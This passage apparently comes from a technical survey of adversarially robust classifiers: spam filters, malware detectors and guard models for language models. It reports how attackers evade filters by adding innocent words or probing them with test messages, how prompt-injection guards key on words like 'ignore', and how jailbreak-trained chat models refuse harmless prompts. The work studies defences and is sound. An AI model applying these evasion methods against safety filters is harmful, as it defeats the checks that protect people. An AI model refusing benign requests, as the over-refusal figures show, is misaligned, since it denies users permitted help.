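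In one of Huber's neighbourhoods, a small share of the data can come from any distribution. The best test then clips the likelihood ratio so that no single observation can have too much influence. Clipping matters when a filter combines several pieces of evidence, such as when it judges a sender by a series of messages.

With the bell curves from the first example (means of 0 and 3), a typical harmful message with a score of 3 multiplies the odds that the sender is harmful by 90. A message with a score of −2 divides them by about 36,000, so a spammer could send one such message to cancel out two typical spam messages. Now suppose that each message from a harmful sender has a 10% chance of coming from some other distribution, while benign senders behave as before. Huber's solution then puts a floor under the likelihood ratio, so that no message can divide the odds by more than about 7. It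 needs no ceiling because the benign distribution hasn't changed. The floor also weakens the evidence from benign senders. Their typical message would otherwise divide the odds by 90, so they now need more than twice as many messages to build up the same evidence of innocence.

A worst-case test remains valid against an attacker who knows it completely. It assumes that the attacker can freely make any change inside a chosen neighbourhood and none outside it, so the result depends on choosing the right neighbourhood. Huber's contamination model lets a few observations change arbitrarily, whereas an evasion attacker is more likely to change every harmful input by a limited amount. Some neighbourhoods have no worst-case solution of this kind. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of those defined by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,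 a common measure of how far one distribution differs from another.

### A spammer who counts the cost

Dalvi and colleagues deduct points for each change instead of setting a hard limit. Their spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered. It loses 1 point for each word added in one version of the game, 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym in another, and 0.1 points for each character added in a third. The spammer looks for the changes that will get a message past the filter with the smallest deduction, and makes them if that deduction is less than 20 points.

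Both players know each other's costs and gains, and the spammer also knows the weight that the filter gives to every word. But the spammer assumes that the filter isn't expecting disguises. The filter exploits this by working out what the spammer will do and recalculating how likely each message is to be spam. The only quantity that changes is the probability of seeing a message x′ given that it is spam:

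> P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered. A message that contains a few oddly innocent words and barely passes the old filter now looks suspicious, because many spam messages would end up in that form.

The table gives the results on the linguistics mailing list, with a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message. Each cell shows the number of spam messages missed (of 481), then the number of legitimate messages blocked (of 2,412).

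| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Adding characters | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 |
| Swapping synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

When spammers added words to their messages, the new filter did slightly better than the ordinary filter had done on unaltered spam. The ordinary filter had missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. The new filter blocked fewer legitimate messages because it was designed for disguised spam and could pass messages that only resembled the undisguised kind.

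That is also a serious weakness. The formula above assigns zero probability to a spam message arriving undisguised if it would be easy to disguise, so the filter would let such a message through. A spammer could therefore beat the filter by sending these messages undisguised. The filter is the best reply to one particular strategy, and the impressive numbers in the table are for that strategy. A worst-case test must also include spammers who don't disguise their messages.

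Dalvi and colleagues also had the spammer and the filter take turns in the version with added words. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Once spammers use innocent words heavily, the next filter stops treating them as innocent. Spammers then abandon them, the words become typical of legitimate mail again, and the cycle repeats. The filter that anticipated the spammer still did much better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round.

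A simpler version of the game, where each change to a message is either impossible or carries a fixed penalty, has a stable outcome in which neither side gains by changing strategy alone. But calculating that outcome requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side knows in practice.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. They study how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to evade it. For linear classifiers, they give efficient reverse engineering algorithms, which they tested on spam data. An operator who keeps the word weights secret may therefore gain time, but shouldn't count on the secret lasting.

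### Detectors that expect evasion

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, extend Neyman-Pearson detection to an attacker who is penalised for altering messages. The attacker sits between users and the detector, and knows whether each user is normal or abnormal, the distribution of each group's messages, and the detector's rule. The penalty, or "lying cost", is λ times the KL divergence between the altered messages and the originals. The attacker minimises the detection rate plus this penalty.

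They first consider a passive detector, which applies the ordinary Neyman-Pearson test and doesn't suspect interference. The attacker's best policy is to leave normal users' messages alone and to move abnormal ones out of the region that the detector flags. If the detector would miss a share m of abnormal messages without an attack, it misses

> m / (m + (1 − m) · e^(−1/λ))

with one. Take the filter from the first example, which misses 25%. If λ is 5, so that lying is expensive, the miss rate rises only to 29%. It reaches 48% when λ is 1 and 98% when λ is 0.2. The false positive rate stays at 1% throughout.

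The least realistic part of this model is the penalty for lying, which depends on how unusual the altered messages are for an abnormal user, not on whether they still do harm. A scam that no longer asks for money would be useless to the scammer, but it would count as a success in the model if it got past the detector.

The second detector is proactive. It accounts for the possibility that an attacker has altered the messages and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each one is to come from a normal user. The attacker in this game seeks only false negatives but alters normal users' messages too, because making them look more suspicious forces the detector to flag messages more cautiously, which helps abnormal ones get through. A cap on false positives estimated from unaltered traffic would therefore no longer hold. An ordinary spammer cannot alter normal users' messages, but someone who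 controls a network connection might be able to.

At equilibrium, the detector flags messages that point strongly enough to an abnormal user and passes those that point clearly to a normal one. For messages in between, the attacker blends the two distributions so that flagging and passing are equally good for the detector. Hu and colleagues plot the equilibrium detection rate against the false alarm rate for a range of settings to produce what they call an equilibrium ROC curve. Unlike an ordinary ROC curve, it shows how well the detector performs after the attacker has responded to each setting.

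The proactive detector caps the probability that a flagged message is innocent, whereas the usual Neyman-Pearson cap limits the false positive rate, the share of innocent messages that the detector flags. When harm is rare, a 1% cap on the first is much stricter than a 1% cap on the second. Like the cost rule, the proactive detector's cap depends on prevalence.

The case study used 25,193 connection records from KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of simulated attacks on a military-style computer network. The detector's only input was whether a log-in had failed, which happened in about 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. The proactive detector's equilibrium curve lay above the passive detector's and mostly above that of a robust test based on *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015), which guarded against any distribution whose density stayed between 0.5 and 1.3 times the assumed one. Because the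 model itself generated the attacks on the detectors, the study illustrates the theory but provides little evidence about real intruders. A single yes-or-no feature also leaves the detector very few ways to respond.

### The price of robustness when harm is rare

Several theoretical results concern how much ordinary accuracy a classifier must give up to withstand attacks. These results are mostly about total errors and attackers who can alter inputs from both classes, so they need some adapting before they apply to safety filters.

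Dobriban and colleagues consider two classes that follow bell curves of equal spread, and an attacker who can move any input by a distance ε. If the classes are equally common, the same classifier makes the fewest errors with and without an attack. By symmetry, its threshold is halfway between the classes. If one class is rarer, no classifier makes the fewest errors both with and without an attack, whether it is a simple rule or a deep network, and however much data it has.

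One of their examples has benign inputs centred on −1, harmful ones on 1, an attacker with a reach of 0.5, and a harmful share of 20%. Without an attack, the best threshold is 0.69, which gives a total error of 11.2%. Under attack, the best threshold is 1.39. Moving to it lowers the error under attack from 20.8% to 18.6% but raises the error without an attack to 13.7%. Without an attack, the filter also misses 65% of harmful inputs at the higher threshold, up from 38%. Optimising for "robustness" here makes the filter much worse at catching harm, because benign inputs are four times as common as harmful ones and the attacker can push them over the threshold too.

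If the attacker could alter only harmful inputs, the best threshold in this example would be 0.67, almost the same as without an attack. If the classes were equally common, the attack would lower it from 0 to −0.25. Robustness would then worsen performance on unaltered inputs even in the balanced case, because the attack is no longer symmetrical. If an operator caps the false positive rate, the cap sets the threshold, and neither prevalence nor a one-sided attack changes it. Robustness then worsens performance on unaltered inputs only through changes to the score, as in the two-feature example.

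More training data cannot remove all the extra error that attacks cause. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, drop the assumption of bell curves and study the worst case over a broad class of distributions. They split the extra error into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from inputs within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary, and some of it remains even if the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly. They also show that, for some attack strengths, a classifier with the best possible rate of ordinary error must have a worse than optimal rate under attack.

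When harmful inputs are rare, total error can hide a safety filter's failure to catch them. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, an attack that gets every harmful input through raises total error by at most 0.01 percentage points but raises the false negative rate to 100%.

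## How should a classifier be trained when only one class will be attacked?

The obvious approach is to train on disguised harmful inputs and ordinary benign ones. This usually makes the classifier better at catching disguised harmful inputs than training it to defend both classes does. But the model may learn to flag anything that looks disguised, so developers of filters for language models often add benign examples that resemble attacks.

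### The one-sided objective

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, with their correct labels. The standard version, whose objective appears in the first section, alters examples of every class. In each round, an attack algorithm searches for the version of each example that the current model gets most wrong, and the training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty on that version. People can also search for these inputs, as they did for a filter that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built to catch descriptions of injuries.

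The one-sided version searches only for disguised harmful examples, and benign examples keep their ordinary loss:

> minimise over θ the sum, over harmful examples i, of max { L( f_θ(x′), harmful ) : x′ in A(x_i) }, plus the sum, over benign examples i, of L( f_θ(x_i), benign )

As before, θ is the model's parameters, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and A(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker could turn x into. One-sided training also takes less compute, because searching A(x) uses most of the compute and is unnecessary for benign examples.

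One-sided training is more accurate than standard adversarial training for the two-feature filter from the previous section. If an attacker can shift the first feature by 1, one-sided training gives that feature half the weight of the second. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter then misses 54% of harmful inputs under attack and 36% without one. Standard adversarial training shifts the benign inputs too, so the filter gives the first feature no weight and misses 63% with or without an attack.

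One-sided training leaves benign inputs unprotected. If someone could raise the first feature of benign inputs by 1, the one-sided filter's false positive rate would rise from 1% to 3%, while the other filter's would stay at 1%. The objective also doesn't cap false positives on unaltered inputs, so the operator still has to set the threshold on fresh benign examples after training.

### Choosing which changes to defend against

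Dalvi and colleagues built a naive Bayes spam filter that took the attacker's aims into account. Zhang and Evans extended the idea to neural networks, with provable guarantees. Their method starts from a cost matrix C, in which the entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker alters an input of class j so that the model assigns it to class k. The entry is zero for changes that would not benefit any attacker. In a safety filter's matrix, the only non-zero entry would be for harmful inputs classified as benign.

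The training loss has two terms:

> average of L( f_θ(x_i), y_i ) over all examples + α · Σ_j (1/N_j) · Σ (over i in class j) log( 1 + Σ_k C_jk · exp( −J_jk(x_i) ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered examples. The second covers only classes with at least one costly change of class. N_j is the number of examples in class j. J_jk(x_i) is a lower bound on the score for class j minus the score for class k under any change the attacker is permitted to make to x_i. If this bound is positive, no permitted change can move x_i from j to k. The bound comes from a method by Wong and Kolter, which replaces the set of outputs an attacker could cause with a larger set that is easier to search. The constant α sets the weight given to robustness.

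For a safety filter, the second term is the average of log(1 + exp(−J)) over harmful examples, multiplied by α. It serves the same purpose as the search in the one-sided objective, but it uses a provable worst case instead of the worst disguise the search found. Dividing by N_j keeps a large benign class from outweighing the robustness of a small harmful one.

Zhang and Evans measured cost-sensitive robust error, the share of examples in the classes of concern that the method could not prove safe from a harmful misclassification. They compared their method with training for overall robustness on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the result for overall robust training, then for cost-sensitive training.

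| Changes to prevent | Cost-sensitive robust error | Ordinary error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 10.1% / 1.0% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| MNIST: 8 to any other digit | 22.3% / 5.8% | 3.4% / 3.4% |
| MNIST: any odd digit to any other digit | 14.5% / 10.0% | 3.4% / 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10: dog to any other class | 57.2% / 28.9% | 31.8% / 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10: any animal to any vehicle | 16.7% / 7.4% | 31.8% / 26.7% |
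| CIFAR-10: any vehicle to any animal | 12.1% / 8.0% | 31.8% / 27.6% |

The largest gains came from protecting against a few specific changes. A filter with two classes can ignore only one of its two possible changes, so the odd-digit task, which protects against half of all changes, is probably a better guide than the change from 4 to 9. Robust error fell by about 30% on the odd-digit task, compared with 90% for the change from 4 to 9.

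Costs can also vary with the severity of the error. In a test loosely modelled on cheque forgery, only changes from a smaller digit to a larger one mattered, and the cost of each was the square of the difference between the digits. Cost-sensitive training cut the average cost of the changes it couldn't rule out from 2.2 to 0.9, with almost no change in ordinary error.

Zhang and Evans argue that overall robust training uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant changes. Their method's lower ordinary error on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, but their loss also includes a separate term for unaltered examples, which the overall method's loss lacks. That term alone could improve ordinary accuracy. They acknowledge that their method works only for small models and simple attacks.

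### Scaling up with randomized smoothing

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the idea to larger networks. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The more lopsided the vote, the further an attacker has to move the input to overturn it. The distance within which this is provably impossible, called the certified radius, is

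> r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where σ is the noise level, p_A is the winner's share of the vote, p_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve.

The cost-sensitive version takes p_B only from classes that would be serious mistakes. Suppose the votes on a tumour scan are 60% for the correct cancer, 35% for another cancer and 5% for a benign growth. With σ = 0.5, the standard radius is 0.16, but the radius is 0.47 if "benign" is the only serious mistake.

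With two classes, the runner-up is always the costly mistake, so the two radii are identical. A binary safety filter can therefore benefit only from Xin and colleagues' training method, which penalises correctly classified examples whose certified radius falls short of a target and sets separate targets for sensitive and other examples.

On CIFAR-10, they chose a single vulnerable class to protect and measured the share of its images with a certified radius above 0.5. Their method reached 54.8%, against 27.3% for the best method that treated all classes alike. Giving the vulnerable class more weight in an existing method reached 53.5%, so most of the gain didn't need the new loss. The new loss helped more on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, where it reached 81.1% against 73.3% for the best reweighted method. In a direct comparison on one harmful misclassification, it did slightly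 better than Zhang and Evans's method on certified robustness (93.5% against 92.4%) and much better on ordinary accuracy (81% against 61%).

The test most like a safety filter used photographs of skin lesions and treated a missed malignant lesion as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The new method found 41% of malignant lesions, compared with 25% for the best of the other smoothing methods. About half of its alarms were correct, as before, so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging lesions less selectively. But it missed 59% of malignant lesions even without any attack, which would be unacceptable in a clinic.

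### Attacks that exploit the cost matrix

Weighting errors differently may also give attackers something new to exploit. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) studied this in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, using image classifiers that had already had adversarial training. They randomly designated 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as sensitive. Mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one carried a penalty of 200 points, the reverse carried 5, and mistakes within either group carried 1 or 2. The cost-sensitive classifier returned the class with the lowest expected penalty instead of the most likely class. On unaltered images, this lowered the average penalty from 6.5 to 2.4 but also lowered accuracy from 68% to 61%.

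They then designed a "maxi-min" attack, which alters an image so that every option available to the classifier has a high expected cost. Against the classifier that ignored costs, this attack raised the average cost to 13.9, while aiming for the wrong class with the highest cost raised it to 8.5. Against the cost-sensitive classifier, the two attacks raised it to 3.5 and 3.0 respectively, and this gap shrank when both had more time to search. Under either attack, the cost-sensitive classifier had a lower average cost than the classifier that ignored costs had on unaltered images.

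A spammer does better to push the spam score as low as possible than to use the maxi-min attack. With two classes, the expected loss of the best decision is highest exactly at the threshold, so the maxi-min attack pushes every input there, whether it is harmful or benign.

Cost-sensitive classifiers may be more vulnerable to attackers who want false positives. When Hartnett and colleagues ran attacks that targeted random wrong classes, accuracy fell to 41% for the cost-sensitive classifier and 57% for the ordinary one. The cost-sensitive classifier's mistakes carried an average penalty of about 5 points, which suggests that many were false alarms.

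### When the model learns the disguise

Unlike an attacked image, which looks much like the original, disguised text often looks very different from ordinary text. A jailbreak may place a request inside a long role-play. A prompt injection, text meant to override a language model's instructions, often contains words such as "ignore". If only the harmful training examples have such features, a model can get a low training loss by flagging those features.

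Suppose 90% of the harmful training examples are role-plays and none of the benign ones are. On new data from the same sources, a filter that flags every role-play would catch about 90% of harmful examples with almost no false positives. But if 5% of real users' harmless requests are role-plays, the filter would wrongly flag all of those. One-sided adversarial training makes this problem worse because it adds disguises only to harmful examples.

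Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe the problem in terms of information. Let φ(x) be a surface feature of a prompt, such as a particular word, and let z be its label. The risk arises when

> I( φ(x); z ) ≫ I( intent(x); z ),

meaning that, in the training data, the surface feature reveals much more about the label than the prompt's intent does.

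Researchers call the resulting false positives over-defence. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for it called NotInject, with 339 harmless prompts each containing one to three words typical of injection attacks, such as "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" They also trained a guard model, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed in the published version, *PIGuard*. The table gives error rates from the 2024 version.

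| Guard | Ordinary benign inputs flagged | Benign inputs with trigger words flagged | Attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 73% | 99% | 3% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 14% | 43% | 51% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 12% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 14% | 13% | 23% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, but only by flagging most inputs, whether malicious or benign. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer example of over-defence because it flagged benign inputs three times as often when they contained trigger words.

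Li, Yu and colleagues tested several guards on the 113 NotInject prompts that have three trigger words each. They say a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but they got that figure by comparing these prompts with a different set of ordinary benign inputs, so the words may not explain the whole gap. In a better test, they removed the trigger words from the same prompts. The false positive rate fell from 54% to 24% for ProtectAIv2 and from 12% to 2% for PromptGuard2, a newer version of Meta's guard. LakeraGuard's rate fell only from 59% to 48%, so most of its false positives had some other cause.

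Models can learn to associate attacks with a position in the prompt as well as with particular words. Li, Yu and colleagues also tested language models that had extra training to resist prompt injection. In that training, the attack often came late in the prompt. When given two harmless exam questions at once, one version of Llama 3 refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Before the extra training, it had refused the second question 4% of the time.

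A small amount of one-sided data can cause over-defence. Li and Liu noticed that their training set had few attacks in formats such as spreadsheets and web pages, so they generated 435 more, with no matching benign examples. These made up less than 1% of the roughly 77,000 training examples. With them, the guard missed 24% of attacks instead of 30%, but it flagged 36% of the NotInject prompts instead of 25%. It also flagged slightly fewer ordinary benign inputs, so on a standard false positive test the guard would have seemed to improve in every way.

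### Benign examples that look like attacks

The usual remedy is to add benign training examples with the same marks, so that the marks no longer predict the label. To find which marks their guard had learned, Li and Liu gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that the guard flagged revealed a bias. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts using the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard from scratch. The retrained guard flagged 13% of NotInject prompts, down from 36%, and missed 23% of attacks, down from 24%. When they instead trained the existing guard further on the new data, it still flagged 32% of NotInject prompts.

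The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because the same language model wrote both the test prompts and the new training prompts from similar instructions. The false positive rate on ordinary inputs also fell from 19% to 14%, which is still far too high for most products. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) similarly report in *CAPTURE* that a guard trained on generated examples made far fewer errors of both kinds on their own datasets.

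In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran a more controlled test on chat models, which refuse requests themselves instead of relying on a separate filter. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts to see how often each prompt worked, then trained the model to respond safely to the ones that had worked most often. In a second version, they alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows results on held-out prompts for two sizes of Llama model.

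| Model and training | Jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreak-like benign prompts refused | Plain benign prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, original | 11.5% | 22% | 5% |
| 8B, attacks only | 2.1% | 84% | 32% |
| 8B, attacks and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49% | 14% |
| 3B, original | 20.1% | 14% | 5% |
| 3B, attacks only | 1.1% | 90% | 55% |
| 3B, attacks and lookalikes | 3.4% | 66% | 19% |

Training on attacks alone made both models refuse most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data only partly fixed this. Choosing the hardest attacks also increased these refusals. When trained on a random half of the attacks instead, plus the lookalikes, the 8B model refused only 30% of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, but 7.9% of jailbreaks worked.

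Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, compared one-sided and two-sided adversarial training on a guard model. Their attack program takes harmful and benign prompts and combines disguises from a library, which grew to 200, until the current guard makes a mistake. The guard then trains on both the original and disguised prompts.

One-sided training, in which only the harmful prompts were disguised, raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the guard flagged from 20% to 41%. It also raised the share of ordinary questions about everyday physical tasks that the guard flagged from 1.2% to 18.5%. Those questions had no disguise, so the guard had become more likely to flag prompts in general, as well as disguised ones. With no benign training examples at all, it flagged 75% and 42%, respectively.

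The one-sided guard also caught more harmful prompts, but Qi and colleagues note that this may only be because it filters more cautiously. No published experiment on text filters appears to have compared the two kinds of training at the same false positive rate, so it is unclear which makes a guard more robust.

Two-sided training also defends against disguises that get harmless requests blocked, which no attacker is looking for under a one-sided threat model. The benign examples are therefore useful mainly because they stop the guard from using the disguise to predict the label. Disguising them at random might do that just as well and leave the guard more capacity for catching attacks. Qi and colleagues didn't test this variant.

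Neither kind of training covers every disguise an attacker might invent. Qi and colleagues withheld some families of attacks from all training. These attacks got past an early version of the guard 54% of the time and the final version 26% of the time.

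## Can a classifier be built so that adding content never helps an attacker?

Yes, a classifier can be built so that adding content to an input never lowers its harmfulness score. Computer scientists call such a classifier monotone. If it would flag a harmful input, it will still flag that input after any amount of content is added. But because nothing in an input can count as evidence that it is harmless, monotone classifiers usually make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. They also offer no guarantee against attackers who delete or rewrite content.

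### The good-word attack

In a good-word attack, like the one Dalvi and colleagues simulated, a spammer adds innocent words to lower a message's total score. Suppose a filter's word weights are +3 for "prize", +2 for "winner", −2 for "seminar" and −1.5 for "agenda", and the filter flags messages that score above 2. A spam message containing "prize" and "winner" scores 5. If the spammer adds "seminar" and "agenda", the message scores 1.5 and gets through with the same sales pitch.

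Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocent words a spammer needs to add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (maxent) filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maxent weights are chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both flagged 10% of legitimate mail, though some of the flagged mail was probably spam that users had mislabelled.

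A spammer with no access to the filter can guess which words have negative weights by picking ones that are common in news articles or other public text but rare in spam. A spammer who can send test messages can find these words more reliably. Starting from one legitimate message and one spam message, the spammer changes one word at a time until the verdict flips, to find a message that the filter only just flags. If adding a word gets this message through, that word must have a negative weight. With many more test messages, the spammer can find out which words have the most negative weights.

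| How the spammer finds words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maxent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing from public text | 112 | 149 |
| 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

These figures are the number of words an attacker must add to get half of the blocked spam through. Without an attack, the maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but attackers could beat it more easily by sending test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights.

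Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammers in this test kept using the same word lists, and real spammers could look for new words.

### Why additions cannot evade a monotone classifier

Treat an input x as a set of features, such as the words in a message. A classifier is monotone if its score s satisfies

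> s(x) ≤ s(x′) whenever x′ contains every feature of x.

Suppose the classifier flags a harmful input x, so s(x) > t. If the attacker can only add features, the modified input x′ contains all of x. Then s(x′) ≥ s(x) > t, so the classifier flags x′ too. The proof doesn't depend on how much the attacker adds or knows.

In the earlier notation, x itself has the lowest score in A(x), so the false negative rate under attack equals the ordinary one. An operator can therefore measure the rate under attack on unaltered harmful examples, without searching for the additions that lower the score most.

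The simplest monotone classifier is a weighted sum with no negative weights. In the example, the weights of "seminar" and "agenda" become zero, and the disguised spam still scores 5. But a university's announcement that mentions a prize winner, a seminar and an agenda now also scores 5. The operator must either flag both messages or raise the threshold and pass both. No other weights would help, because the filter counts only these four words and their counts are the same in both messages.

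Kouzemtchenko (2018) explains in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* that a monotone detector can't learn any rule that requires something to be absent, such as "A and B without C means malware", even if the rule would be useful. An ordinary detector can learn that rule, but an attacker can defeat it by adding C.

### Networks without negative weights

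A developer can train such a model by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* applies this method to two malware detectors and two spam filters. The attackers knew the models completely but could only add content.

| Classifier | Attack on the ordinary version | Harmful items missed without attack, ordinary / non-negative |
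| --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv, which reads a program's raw bytes | 95% evaded by adding an unused section | 2.8% / 11.2% |
| Malware detector based on six-byte sequences | all evaded with 41 added sequences | 1.3% / 11.5% |
| Spam filter, 2006 data | all evaded with 7 added words | 0.7% / 18.0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 data | all evaded with 4 added words | 0.1% / 6.0% |

Attackers could not evade three of the four non-negative versions by adding content. Making the spam filters non-negative also increased their false positives. On the 2006 data, the reported figures imply that the share of legitimate mail flagged rose from about 5% to about 15%.

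MalConv was the exception, as 0.6% of files still evaded its non-negative version. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the model had learned to count padding as weak evidence that a file was malicious. Adding a section to a file replaced some of the padding, which lowered the score. A monotone model is therefore not enough if adding content to a file can remove a feature the model reads.

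Constraining only the last layer of a network with several layers is also not enough, although *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* suggests that it is. Added features can still shrink the values that earlier layers pass on. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) constrained only the last layer of an Android malware detector, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model still evaded it every time.

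Kouzemtchenko required non-negative weights in every layer of a similar network and found a much smaller loss of accuracy. On 129,013 Android apps, the ordinary and non-negative networks both missed 6.3% of malware, but the false positive rate was 0.21% for the ordinary network and 0.75% for the non-negative one. Adding content to malware evaded the ordinary network 97% of the time and never evaded the non-negative one. Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them gave worse results on all three measures.

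### Choosing features that attackers can only add

A monotone score gives no protection when it relies on features that an attacker can easily remove. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined which changes an attacker could easily make to the features used by an existing detector for Windows programs. They dropped features that an attacker could change in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They kept imported code libraries, because a malware author can easily import extra ones but may need the existing ones.

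They reversed or merged other features to make them fit. An attacker can strip Microsoft's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature became "not signed by Microsoft". Attackers can also easily swap one packer, a tool that hides a program's contents, for another, so the separate features for each packer became a single feature for using any packer.

Incer and colleagues tested the detector on data from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. At a false positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one caught 61.9%. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It results from both dropping features and requiring monotonicity.

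An operator can avoid most of this loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one does. In one test, this combination caught 73% of malware with a 1.1% false positive rate, compared with 74% and 0.9% for the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of malware by itself, so adding content could make the combination miss at most another 17%. To keep false positives near 1%, each detector needed a stricter threshold than it would have had alone.

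Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, citing this research. They catch less malware overall than its ordinary models, so the company runs both. One monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. The company reports that some malware authors have obtained trusted signatures by impersonating real businesses, so its monotone models ignore signatures. Incer and colleagues counted only signatures from well-known firms, checked by hand, but their guarantee still fails if an attacker obtains one of those.

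The same idea works for detectors that monitor a program as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line of the program's activity log can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. Malware then can't lower that probability by running harmless operations for a while.

### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) show in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that any fully robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one that works on suitably processed features. They assume an attacker can make changes from a fixed list, in any order and any number of times. A detector is robust if no series of these changes turns a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one.

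The result is easiest to see if the processed feature is the robust detector's verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The permitted changes never change a 1 to a 0, so a classifier that outputs only this feature is monotone. The published proof instead orders programs by score, which requires that the permitted changes never lower the score. This requirement is stricter than the paper's definition of robustness, which concerns only the verdict.

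The result applies only to detectors that withstand every permitted change to every program they flag. For these detectors, requiring monotonicity doesn't reduce accuracy any further than robustness already does, provided that the developer can find the right features. The result doesn't include a method for finding them.

ERDALT, a method from the same paper, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. An attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to a near-equivalent, CreateFileEx. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's, so neither count is safe to use, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT learns weighted sums of this kind in a first layer L, then feeds them to a monotone network.

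Let δ be the change that one of the attacker's steps makes to the original features. Training pushes L towards satisfying L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known δ. Because L is linear, the effect of a whole attack is

> L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0,

so no input to the monotone network can fall. This is a guarantee only if training includes every possible δ and the condition holds for all of them. There must also be a finite number of them, which is unrealistic for some common features. The effect of adding text on the proportion of each byte in a program, for example, depends on what the program already contains.

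Gimenez and colleagues tested ERDALT on Windows programs with eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds per program. The table shows the area under the ROC curve and the share of 200 initially detected malware samples that were still detected under every attack.

| Detector | Area under the curve | Withstood all attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network on the original features | 87.4% | 71.5% |
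| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest without the features that attacks lowered | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone network did worse than the ordinary one on both measures because the attacks could lower many of the original features. ERDALT fixed most of this problem. However, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) did better on both measures after the researchers removed every feature that the example attacks lowered. The forest has no guarantee, but neither does ERDALT when its list of changes is incomplete.

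### MalSets

MalSets, the Android malware detector that Herzog and colleagues published in November 2026, is designed to lose less accuracy than earlier monotone detectors. It treats an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls.

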